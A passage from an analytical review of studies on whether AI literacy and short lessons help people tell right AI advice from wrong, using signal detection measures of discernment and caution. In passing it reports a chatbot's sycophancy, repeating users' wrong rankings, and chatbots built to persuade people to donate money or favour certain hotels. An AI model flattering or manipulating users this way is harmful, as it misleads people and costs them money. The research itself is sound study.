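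A larger problem is that switching is sometimes the right choice. Suppose 100 recommendations contradict people's first answers, and half of the recommendations are right. Someone who switches 25 times might accept 20 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones. Someone who switches 16 times might accept 8 of each. The second person looks less gullible on the curve but accepts more wrong advice and is no better than chance at telling right advice from wrong.

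Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring discernment in an appendix. They count a switch as accurate if it replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of accurate switches rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it covers only switches, so it leaves out the good advice people turned down.

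### Cadets and civilians

A follow-up shows how hard it is to attribute a difference between groups to AI knowledge. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised AI index, against 0.25 for the civilians, and 14 per cent of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly.

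In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the plane, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. These percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

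Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, and conclude that the cadets' training did not make them more willing to accept good advice. That conclusion looks unreliable, because the civilians' 718 rejections amount to about nine-tenths of all the rounds in which they could have received right advice. The count most likely includes rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, so they could not have switched to it. If so, we can learn little from the figures about under-reliance in either group.

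Cadets do seem to accept wrong advice less often, but AI knowledge may not be the reason. In a regression that included the AI index, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, cadets still had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice, while the AI index made no detectable difference.

The cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. They had studied warfighting and expected to use such systems in their careers, which may have led them to take the task more seriously. They identified 77 per cent of the practice planes correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from a source they don't much trust. The cadets also took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

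The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent) as when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent), while the civilians treated the two alike. The cadets' approach would be sensible in most real settings, but it could not help in the experiment because the researchers had made the advice equally likely to be right in both cases.

### Clinicians who ignored the recommendation

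Doctors who say they know machine learning also seem to follow its recommendations less. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician judged five cases without a recommendation, eight with a correct one and four with a wrong one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented each as the output of a different machine-learning model. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored the possible treatments beforehand.

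Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". This gap is weak evidence that knowledge prevents over-reliance, because Jacobs and colleagues did not report the figures separately for right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning also chose worse treatments (a correlation of −0.19) and felt more confident in their choices (0.13). Ignoring nearly all the recommendations was a poor strategy, because two-thirds of them were right. Following every one would have earned a score of 0.67 out of 1, while clinicians averaged 0.36 with or without recommendations.

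Clinicians familiar with machine learning also rated the recommendations as more helpful than the others did (a correlation of 0.32), even though they hardly ever followed them. Some of them may have answered carelessly. The researchers recruited through social media and gave each participant a $20 gift card, and a fifth of the clinicians claimed extreme familiarity with machine learning, a high share for psychiatrists in 2019. The experts had scored 24 drugs, so someone picking among them at random would match the recommendation about 4 per cent of the time, close to the 5 per cent observed. Jacobs and colleagues excluded people for lack of prescribing experience, a missing specialty or living abroad, but do not mention an attention check.

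Another possible explanation is that these clinicians trusted their own habits. If so, the result reflects caution, and the patients in the vignettes would have been better off if the clinicians had been slightly less confident.

### Programming students

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), fifty undergraduates on computing courses solved 14 short Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. Eight suggestions were correct, and six contained a planted mistake, such as a faulty loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Beforehand, the students rated their programming literacy, including whether they could read other people's code. They also rated their AI literacy on four items, including whether they understood the risks of AI assistants and could write effective prompts.

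Students who rated their programming literacy higher rejected fewer sound suggestions (a correlation of −0.44) and made more correct decisions overall (0.37). AI literacy had no significant relationship with either outcome. Nothing the researchers measured before the task, including both kinds of literacy, predicted over-reliance.

This fits the idea that knowing the subject helps people recognise a good answer. A student who can follow the code can see that a suggestion will work without needing an opinion about chatbots. It is less clear why the same students did not also catch more of the planted mistakes. Perhaps a missing parenthesis is easy to overlook even for good programmers.

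The study was a pilot with 50 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and a modest benefit of AI literacy could have gone unnoticed. The researchers tested many correlations, and the one between programming literacy and under-reliance is among the few strong enough to remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. All the literacy scores were self-ratings.

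After the task, students who had accepted more wrong suggestions tended to trust the chatbot more (correlation 0.44) and to be more satisfied with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suspect a loop in which each unnoticed mistake adds to the student's trust. The correlations fit that account, but they would also appear if trusting students accepted more suggestions from the start. Students were partly aware of their overreliance, since those who said afterwards that they had relied on the chatbot too much tended to have done so (0.36).

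### Confident, but no more accurate

Fernandes and colleagues asked whether people know how well they are doing when they work with AI. Their 246 participants answered 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools and had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per question. Participants then estimated how many they had got right and filled in SNAIL.

Participants got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 9.5 for people without AI in an earlier study and 13.7 for ChatGPT alone. They thought they had got 16.5 right. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21).

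Everyone had the same assistant, so AI-literate people should have scored higher if they were better at rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answers. Neither technical understanding (−0.06) nor critical appraisal (0.06), the part of SNAIL that sounds most like discernment, was related to the score. Even the best participants got only 16 questions right, which left limited room for a difference to appear. Still, this is a fair test of whether self-rated literacy helps people work with a fallible AI, and the results show no sign that it does.

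The researchers also measured how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy from question to question. Given one question a participant got right and one they got wrong, the chance that they were more confident about the right one was 62 per cent on average, where 50 per cent would mean no insight into their own accuracy. People with higher SNAIL scores were more confident in general, but their confidence tracked their accuracy no better than other people's did.

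Technical understanding accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how far people overestimated their scores. Participants completed SNAIL after the task, so those who believed they had just done very well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills more generously. A second study, which had 452 participants and paid for accurate estimates, found the same general pattern.

Horowitz and Kahn expected overconfidence to peak among people with a little knowledge and then subside, but among the ChatGPT users the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared, and people who claimed more technical knowledge overestimated themselves more. However, SNAIL measures what people claim to know, so many of these users may have been the overconfident beginners Horowitz and Kahn described.

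### Wanting to use AI

Using scored tests, Tully and colleagues found across seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were usually keener to use AI. Before those studies, majorities in four polls had expected the opposite, and all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company had said they would aim new AI products at more literate customers.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took the 25-question test and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, so ten more correct answers predicted a rating about half a point lower. About 42 per cent of the students failed an attention check, which is worrying, although excluding them did not change the significance of the result.

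Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, particularly when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a love poem, and that people who know about pattern-matching feel less awe. Less literate people were keener on AI even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. In another study with about 1,000 people, those who scored lower were more willing to leave a task to AI when it seemed to call for distinctly human qualities, while those who scored higher were more willing when it did not.

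Nobody in these studies had to accept or reject a wrong output, so they show who would choose to use AI but not who would catch its mistakes. Wanting AI less for poems and more for calculations could reflect good judgement or disenchantment. The loan officer's work looks more like calculation than poetry, so an officer who knows more about AI may be more inclined than her colleagues to let the model decide.

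### Trained physicians and flawed advice

The most direct evidence about trained people comes from a randomised trial of physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that physicians trained in AI literacy were still vulnerable to errors in a model's advice.

The trial cannot show whether AI literacy training works, because it had no untrained comparison group. All the physicians had taken the training and were randomly assigned to receive either flawed or sound advice. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse. The trial does show that physicians with this sort of training are still noticeably susceptible to flawed advice. Sánchez treats a finding as only a "signal" if it rests on a single study, or on a trial without the comparison that its conclusion needs.

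His review also describes a trial in which physicians made the opposite mistake. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Presumably many of the physicians discounted answers that would have raised their scores, or never asked for them, so a course that only made them warier would not have helped.

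### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Measure of AI knowledge | Outcome compared with it | Right and wrong advice separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Index of quiz answers, exposure and experience | Changing an answer after AI advice | Only in an appendix |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same index with different weights | Changing to a wrong answer | Yes |
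| Jacobs and colleagues | One self-rating | Choosing the recommended drug | No |
| Pitts and colleagues | Four self-ratings | Following or rejecting suggestions | Yes |
| Fernandes and colleagues | SNAIL | Actual and estimated test scores | No |
| Tully and colleagues | Scored tests | Willingness to use AI | No advice given |

Only Kahn and colleagues and Pitts and colleagues related AI knowledge specifically to the acceptance of wrong advice, and neither found a significant relationship. The apparent benefits of knowledge come mainly from studies that counted how often people followed advice of any kind, a measure that can't distinguish general caution from the ability to spot wrong advice. The best evidence would relate scores on a reasonably long test to the acceptance of wrong outputs, but no study in the table does this.

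Work on explanations has the same weakness. *Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance* (Kühl, Meske and colleagues, 2024) found that people complied more with an AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, and that compliance also varied with AI literacy. But a change in compliance, like a change in switching, could make people's decisions better or worse.

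The results also depend on who took part. Almost everyone in the nine-country survey knew little about AI, so even its "high" scorers might be novices compared with engineers. The programming students all had some technical education, so that sample left out people with none. If knowledge helps only above some level, a study that recruits nobody above that level could miss the benefit. A survey of the general public is also a poor guide to data scientists.

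In the nine-country survey, people with more AI background also trusted AI more, and people who trusted it more were readier to take its advice. Enthusiasm for AI could therefore hide a real benefit of knowing about it. Understanding how models fail might make people reject more wrong answers, while the enthusiasm that comes with it makes them accept more advice. The two tendencies could cancel out, and a researcher would find no relationship between AI knowledge and reliance on wrong advice. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

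Subject skill is probably the most important of the traits that tend to accompany AI literacy. Better programmers made better decisions about code, and people who had identified every practice plane correctly changed their answers less often after AI advice (18 per cent) than people who had identified none (over 25 per cent). People who know a lot about AI are also often well educated and good with numbers, and may do better on a task for those reasons alone. Researchers can adjust for such differences, as Kahn and colleagues did, but only for the ones they have measured.

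For these reasons, a correlation between AI literacy and reliance on wrong advice, whether positive or negative, is a poor predictor of what a lesson would do. A lesson teaches some facts about AI and perhaps a habit of checking. It does not supply the years of practice, the mathematical ability or the curiosity that led other people to learn about AI, so it might help less than a comparison of experts and novices suggests. It might also help more, because it could teach people to spot errors directly, while much of what SNAIL covers is unrelated to that skill.

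The correlations are useful to employers who are considering selecting staff for AI literacy instead of teaching it. A bank that gave its loan officers SNAIL and sent the doubtful applications to the highest scorers would be choosing people who feel confident about AI, and nothing in these studies suggests that those officers would catch more of the model's mistakes.

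## Becoming more cautious versus becoming more discerning

If loan officers accept fewer of a model's mistakes after a lesson about AI, the lesson may have improved their discernment or only made them more cautious. Researchers often record too little to tell which. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance, though some that lacked one of these measures may have captured the same information in another way.

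*Signal detection theory* separates becoming more cautious from becoming more discerning. Psychologists first applied it to perception, where a person who reports more faint tones may have sharper hearing or may say "yes" more readily. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

### Two formulas

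Let H be the share of right outputs that people accept, and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then:

discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Each percentage point changes z more near the ends of the scale, so going from 94 to 99 per cent adds 0.77, while going from 50 to 55 adds 0.13.

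*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning behind the formulas. In the loan officer's case, each prediction strikes her as more or less convincing, and she accepts those that pass some threshold. Right predictions tend to seem more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If both form bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The value of c is how far her threshold lies from the point where the curves cross, and it is positive if she leans towards rejecting and negative if she leans towards accepting.

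A lesson can change how readily people trust a model, how well they distinguish its correct outputs from its errors, or both. Distinguishing them better requires visible signs of error and the skill to recognize those signs, but people can become more or less trusting without either.

The table shows three officers with the same discernment and different thresholds.

| Officer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap | d′ | c |
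|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 84% | 14 points | 1 | −1.5 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1 | 0 |
| Strict | 16% | 2% | 14 points | 1 | 1.5 |

The neutral officer would look by far the best of the three if we judged them by the gap alone. Stanislaw and Todorov list this gap among the measures that mix caution with discernment.

The value of d′ is independent of caution only if the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers cannot check this when participants only accept or reject outputs. They would need graded answers, such as how sure each person is that an output is right.

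### A short lesson for school-leavers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a full lesson about ChatGPT, and seventeen read only its opening, a general introduction to the chatbot's uses and strengths. The full lesson also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed screenshots of errors, including an invented Olympic medallist. It warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when wrong, and told students to ask more than once, request the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. On average, students spent 4.3 minutes on the full lesson and 0.9 minutes on the opening alone.

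Everyone then worked through eight puzzles from a mathematics contest for younger pupils. Each came with a worked solution that GPT-4o had produced, and four of the solutions were wrong. Students either used ChatGPT's answer or picked their own from four options.

The case for teaching depends on wrong solutions containing signs of error, and these did. One puzzle listed four people's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but its solution gave someone an age of 6. Another solution gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted it.

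Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9 per cent in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rejected 36.8 per cent of the right suggestions, compared with 19.1 per cent, and this difference was significant (p = 0.025). The formulas give:

| | Control text | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (H) | 80.9% | 63.2% |
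| Wrong suggestions accepted (F) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| z(H) | 0.874 | 0.336 |
| z(F) | 0.148 | −0.033 |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The control group leaned clearly towards accepting, and the lesson brought students close to neutral. But discernment did not improve, and on these figures it halved. In a study that measured only over-reliance, the shift towards neutral would have looked like a small improvement.

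If the lesson had only made people more cautious, d′ would have stayed at 0.73. At that d′, a group that accepted 63.2 per cent of right suggestions would have accepted only about 35 per cent of wrong ones, but Puppart and Aru observed 48.7 per cent. The extra rejections therefore fell mostly on right suggestions.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson put students off ChatGPT in general, because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance did fall a little, but the experiment was too small to measure the change precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, which includes the 21-point fall that caution alone would predict. The drop in discernment is just as uncertain. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank by 10.5 points, with a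 standard error of roughly 12 if each student's two error rates were unrelated. More caution with unchanged discernment is therefore a reasonable reading of the data, and improved discernment is the hardest to defend.

Decision times show the same pattern. Students who spent longer on wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on right suggestions also rejected more of them (0.35). These correlations are therefore not a clear argument for slowing people down. The lesson did not make students slower.

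The lesson did make students feel better informed. On a four-point scale, they agreed more strongly than the control group that they knew how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77). They reported no significant gain in knowledge of its limitations, though much of the lesson covered those limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that students may have already known about them.

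### When the extra caution would pay

Whether the lesson helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. It prevented 7.2 mistaken acceptances for every 100 wrong suggestions and caused 17.7 mistaken rejections for every 100 right ones. If *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the lesson pays when

7.2 × w > 17.7 × (1 − w)

which means when w is above about 0.71. The students' ChatGPT was wrong half the time, so the lesson raised their mistakes from 37.5 to 42.8 per 100 suggestions. Few people would go on consulting a chatbot that was wrong more than 71 per cent of the time.

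The result changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. With half the suggestions wrong, the lesson would break even if accepting a wrong answer did about 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 7.4 times as much harm. A bank that loses far more on a defaulted loan than it earns on a sound one might be willing to turn down more of the sound applicants its model recommends to avoid more defaults.

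A student who rejects a wrong suggestion also still has to find the right answer. Students rejected wrong suggestions 69 times and then answered correctly in only 22 of those cases, while guessing at random among the four options would have produced about 17 correct answers. Over all eight puzzles, students got 43 per cent right, whereas accepting every ChatGPT suggestion would have got them 50 per cent. Assuming both groups did equally well after rejecting a wrong suggestion, the lesson would increase the number of correct final answers only if the AI were wrong more than about 89 per cent of the time.

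### Weak points in the calculation

One feature of the design probably exaggerates the harm. To stop students from refusing automatically, Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options that followed a refusal. Students who refused a correct suggestion could therefore no longer answer correctly, and the instructions did not warn them of this. Some may have clicked "no" to work the puzzle out first, then reached the same answer as ChatGPT and found it missing. The lesson ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking", which could encourage this behaviour. In ordinary use, these students would lose a few minutes and still get the right answer.

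The lesson and control groups may also have differed in diligence. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. If they did not apply a similar rule to the much shorter control text, only the lesson group lost its least careful readers.

The values of d′ and c come from group averages because individual scores would not work. Each student saw only four right and four wrong suggestions, and a quarter of the students accepted all four right ones. An acceptance rate of 100 per cent has an infinite z, so researchers have to adjust such scores before using them. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's data only when those people are similar in both caution and discernment, which these students were not. In the control group, acceptance of wrong suggestions had a standard deviation of 34 points, more than the 25 or so expected if each student had decided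 on all four by coin flip. Averaging over such a mixed group usually makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical member.

These flaws don't strengthen the case for the lesson, because they affect the size of the harm and were not masking a clear benefit. But the 71 per cent figure describes one small sample and should not be used as a general threshold.

### Better results from accepting more

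Accuracy can also rise without any gain in discernment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on both the photographs and the technical details. One group saw only its overall verdict. Other groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone, a written explanation, or both. Each person judged 16 cars, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right about 75 per cent of them.

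Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, the share of decisions in which people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. It rose from 61.8 per cent with the overall verdict alone to 66.9 per cent with the separate verdicts and explanations. But people accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, and acceptance of wrong advice from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent.

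d′ barely changed, going from 0.31 to 0.38, while c fell from −0.31 to −0.56. Accuracy improved because three-quarters of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from 55.8 to 56.4 per cent. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 per cent, better than any of the four groups.

Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed with each other. On those listings, it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. Agreement was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers had made the AI right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. The verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same errors. Someone with an AI background has reason to discount that kind of agreement, but the experiment does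 not show whether such people did, because Mishra and colleagues recorded familiarity with AI only as a control variable. People who knew more about cars did override more of the wrong advice.

The fuller display can still help a buyer who knows less than the model, since such a buyer does better by accepting more of its advice. But it would lead buyers to accept a worse model's advice just as readily, and a bank that judged its training by accuracy alone would not notice.

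### How much caution is right

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out that the best c depends on how accurate the person and the AI are on their own. A neutral c is best when they are equally accurate. People should lean towards accepting when the AI is more accurate, and towards rejecting when they are more accurate themselves.

Berger and colleagues then applied the same formulas to ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and false headlines. They counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's own judgement. People switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and strongly inclined to keep their own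 answer. The AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. In every 100 decisions, it disagreed with the person about 34 times, and was right in about 21 of those cases and wrong in about 13. Always switching would have given about 21 right answers in those 34 cases, while people's actual choices gave about 17 or 18, so a lesson that made these people warier would have made their decisions worse.

The students in Estonia showed the opposite tendency, but the figures are not directly comparable. The students did not give their own answers before seeing ChatGPT's, so some of the answers they accepted were ones they would have reached anyway.

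Four of the ten datasets included conditions in which the AI explained its advice, sixteen in total. Berger and colleagues expected that explanations might increase discernment, but they found no clear pattern in either d′ or c, and no systematic difference between people who were good at the task and people who were bad at it. In Spillner and colleagues' student drop-out experiment, people with AI experience who saw bar charts had a d′ of about −0.15 by the same formula, which is effectively zero in so small a group.

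Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that does not require discernment. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and when the two disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it required a second opinion in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

An employer who prefers to train people can correct misplaced caution fairly easily by telling them how often the AI is right on the kind of case in front of them. Teaching discernment takes more work because people have to learn what a mistake looks like, and it may also make them more cautious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that earlier training in spotting AI-generated faces made people nearly 20 points more accurate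 on the fakes but 5 points less accurate on real photographs. The paper's own brief, expert-led training improved accuracy on both.

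## Which kinds of instruction change how people judge AI output

The intelligence analysts who trained on AI-generated images became better at judging both the fakes and the real photographs. The Estonian school-leavers who read about ChatGPT rejected more of its right answers but did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones. Both lessons were brief, so the difference may come from what people did during them. Other researchers have given people facts and warnings about AI, had them practise with a chatbot, or confronted them with mistakes.

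### Facts and warnings

In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin warned people that a machine-learning model may do worse on cases unlike those it learned from. People who read the warning relied less on the model's wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases.

Such a warning can improve discernment even if nobody learns to read an explanation. Suppose a bank trained its model on city workers and now also uses it to score farmers. The model is right about 90 of 100 city workers and 50 of 100 farmers. A loan officer who accepts 80 per cent of its outputs at random has no discernment, because she accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate. After the warning, she accepts 90 per cent of the outputs about city workers and 50 per cent of those about farmers, still at random within each group. To do this, she only needs to know which applicants are farmers. She now accepts 106 of the 140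 right outputs (76 per cent) and 34 of the 60 wrong ones (57 per cent), a gap of 19 percentage points.

A fall in over-reliance does not by itself prove that people judge AI output better. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) compared machine learning tutorials and concluded that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people rely on models more appropriately. If only some people benefit, an average over everyone may show little effect.

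Morrill and Noetel (2023) report a better result from reading alone. After people read a five-minute text on AI literacy, both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, so their discernment improved. Puppart and Aru's students spent almost as long on their text without becoming more discerning, so reading time cannot explain the difference. It might be due to the content, the task or the small number of Estonian students.

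Many short lessons have not been tested this way. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues with five three-minute videos that explained AI and contrasted good and bad ways of using ChatGPT. Viewers gained more knowledge of AI and more confidence in their own abilities than people who spent the same time on something else. Neither gain shows that they would accept fewer wrong answers, and the physicians who followed flawed advice had also taken AI literacy training.

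Lessons in prompting may even do harm on tasks where the AI is weak. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. The evidence for the ten-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups is weaker than the evidence that using GPT-4 lowered accuracy, but the gap fits the idea that people expect more from a tool they have just learned to use.

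### Two hours of practice

The longest lesson of this kind was a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. It began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class then discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Small groups received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, and tried it. They judged the answer and, if needed, rewrote the prompt or asked a further question. None of these exercises resembled the later test.

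Two days later, 116 pupils worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of the prompts contained everything the chatbot needed. The other half left out something important, so the chatbot tended to give a general or incomplete answer. The researchers did not tell pupils about this difference.

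| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a further question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils rejected clearly more of the incomplete prompts than the comparison group did, but only slightly more of the complete ones. This suggests they were better at telling the two apart, although the difference between the groups was not significant on the researchers' test of discernment for prompts (p = 0.15).

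The workshop also seems to have helped pupils judge answers as well as prompts. After accepting a prompt, pupils judged whether the chatbot had answered correctly. Both groups were more likely to judge an answer correct when the prompt was better, but the odds ratio for this link was about 2.5 times as large among workshop pupils. Since incomplete prompts usually led to poor answers, the researchers interpret this as more accurate judgement.

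The study did not collect the pupils' chats, to protect their privacy, so the answers could not be checked one by one. A pupil may have doubted an answer because the prompt looked vague, without reading the answer any more closely. That would be a useful habit, but it would not carry over to a loan screen, where the officer does not write the question. The comparison also covers only prompts that pupils had accepted. Workshop pupils had rejected more of the bad ones, so the two groups were judging slightly different sets.

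The workshop may have made rejecting a prompt less harmful to pupils' scores. Pupils without it scored 4.3 points lower on problems where they rejected a complete prompt than on problems where they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher when they rejected one. Similarly, the Estonian students seldom found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Being suspicious does less harm to people who know how to ask again or start over.

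Whole classes joined one group or the other according to the timetable, not at random, so the groups may have differed in science ability. The control classes had no alternative lesson. Workshop pupils had to attend on two days to be counted in the results, and 27 of them missed the test, while control pupils had to attend only once. If the absent pupils were less keen or less able, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The gain in the final score was about one point out of 20, small enough that such differences could have produced it.

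### When the AI repeats the user's mistakes

Some lessons focus on a single fault of AI systems, such as *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson about sycophancy on 60 people with little chatbot experience and an average age of 50.

Participants ranked items by how much each would help them survive an imagined emergency. They first ranked the items alone, then discussed them with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. They did this for two emergencies before the lesson and two after it. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts, giving most weight to the items near the top.

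All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. In a second video, 28 of them learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for an AI that was merely agreeing with them and to prevent this in five ways, such as leaving their own opinion out of the prompt, asking for criticism, and asking for evidence.

The special lesson did not make final rankings more accurate. A participant's first ranking was the only significant predictor of the last one. People who began with a poor ranking also got poorer advice, because the chatbot tended to repeat their errors. On average, participants' top six included 2.2 items that were not in the experts' top six, and each such item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's top six.

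People who do not know that a chatbot may repeat their own answers back to them may take its agreement as a second opinion, when it partly reflects what they told it. People who had the special lesson did not stop the chatbot from repeating their wrong items, but they did reduce exact copying, where the chatbot put a wrong item in the same place in the ranking as the user had. The odds of exact copying fell to about a quarter of what the control group's results would have predicted. However, before the lesson, the chatbot's ordering of wrong items had matched the users' more closely in this group than in the control group, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean.

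The lesson may have failed to improve decisions because it dealt only with what people typed. A user who leaves her opinion out of the prompt gets a less biased answer, but she still has to judge whether it is good, and these tasks gave her little to check it against. The control group had also heard about sycophancy in the first video, which made it harder for the lesson to show a benefit. Koyuturk and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and with 60 people they could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

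### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a more unusual lesson, a game in which players act as a language model going through the stages of training. Players first choose the most likely next word in a sentence, then answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally pick the response that a scoring program would reward. After each choice, they see their score change and read a short note on a topic such as why models invent facts. The game includes examples of manipulative and stereotyped text.

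Of 274 American adults, 141 played the game and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Players then rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.2 compared with 51.4 out of 70 on a ten-item questionnaire. They rated themselves higher even on choosing tools to program an AI, though they had only picked between ready-made answers. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

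Each person then met a chatbot that tried to persuade them. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped with a hotel booking while favouring certain hotels. The odds of giving in were 42 per cent lower for players than for people who had watched the video. If half of the video group had given in, about 37 per cent of the players would have done so. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

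It is hard to say whether players became more discerning or more cautious. They gave in less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which suggests caution. But among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the video group (an average of $71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82), which suggests discernment. These averages leave out everyone who refused, however, so the differences may only reflect who chose to pay.

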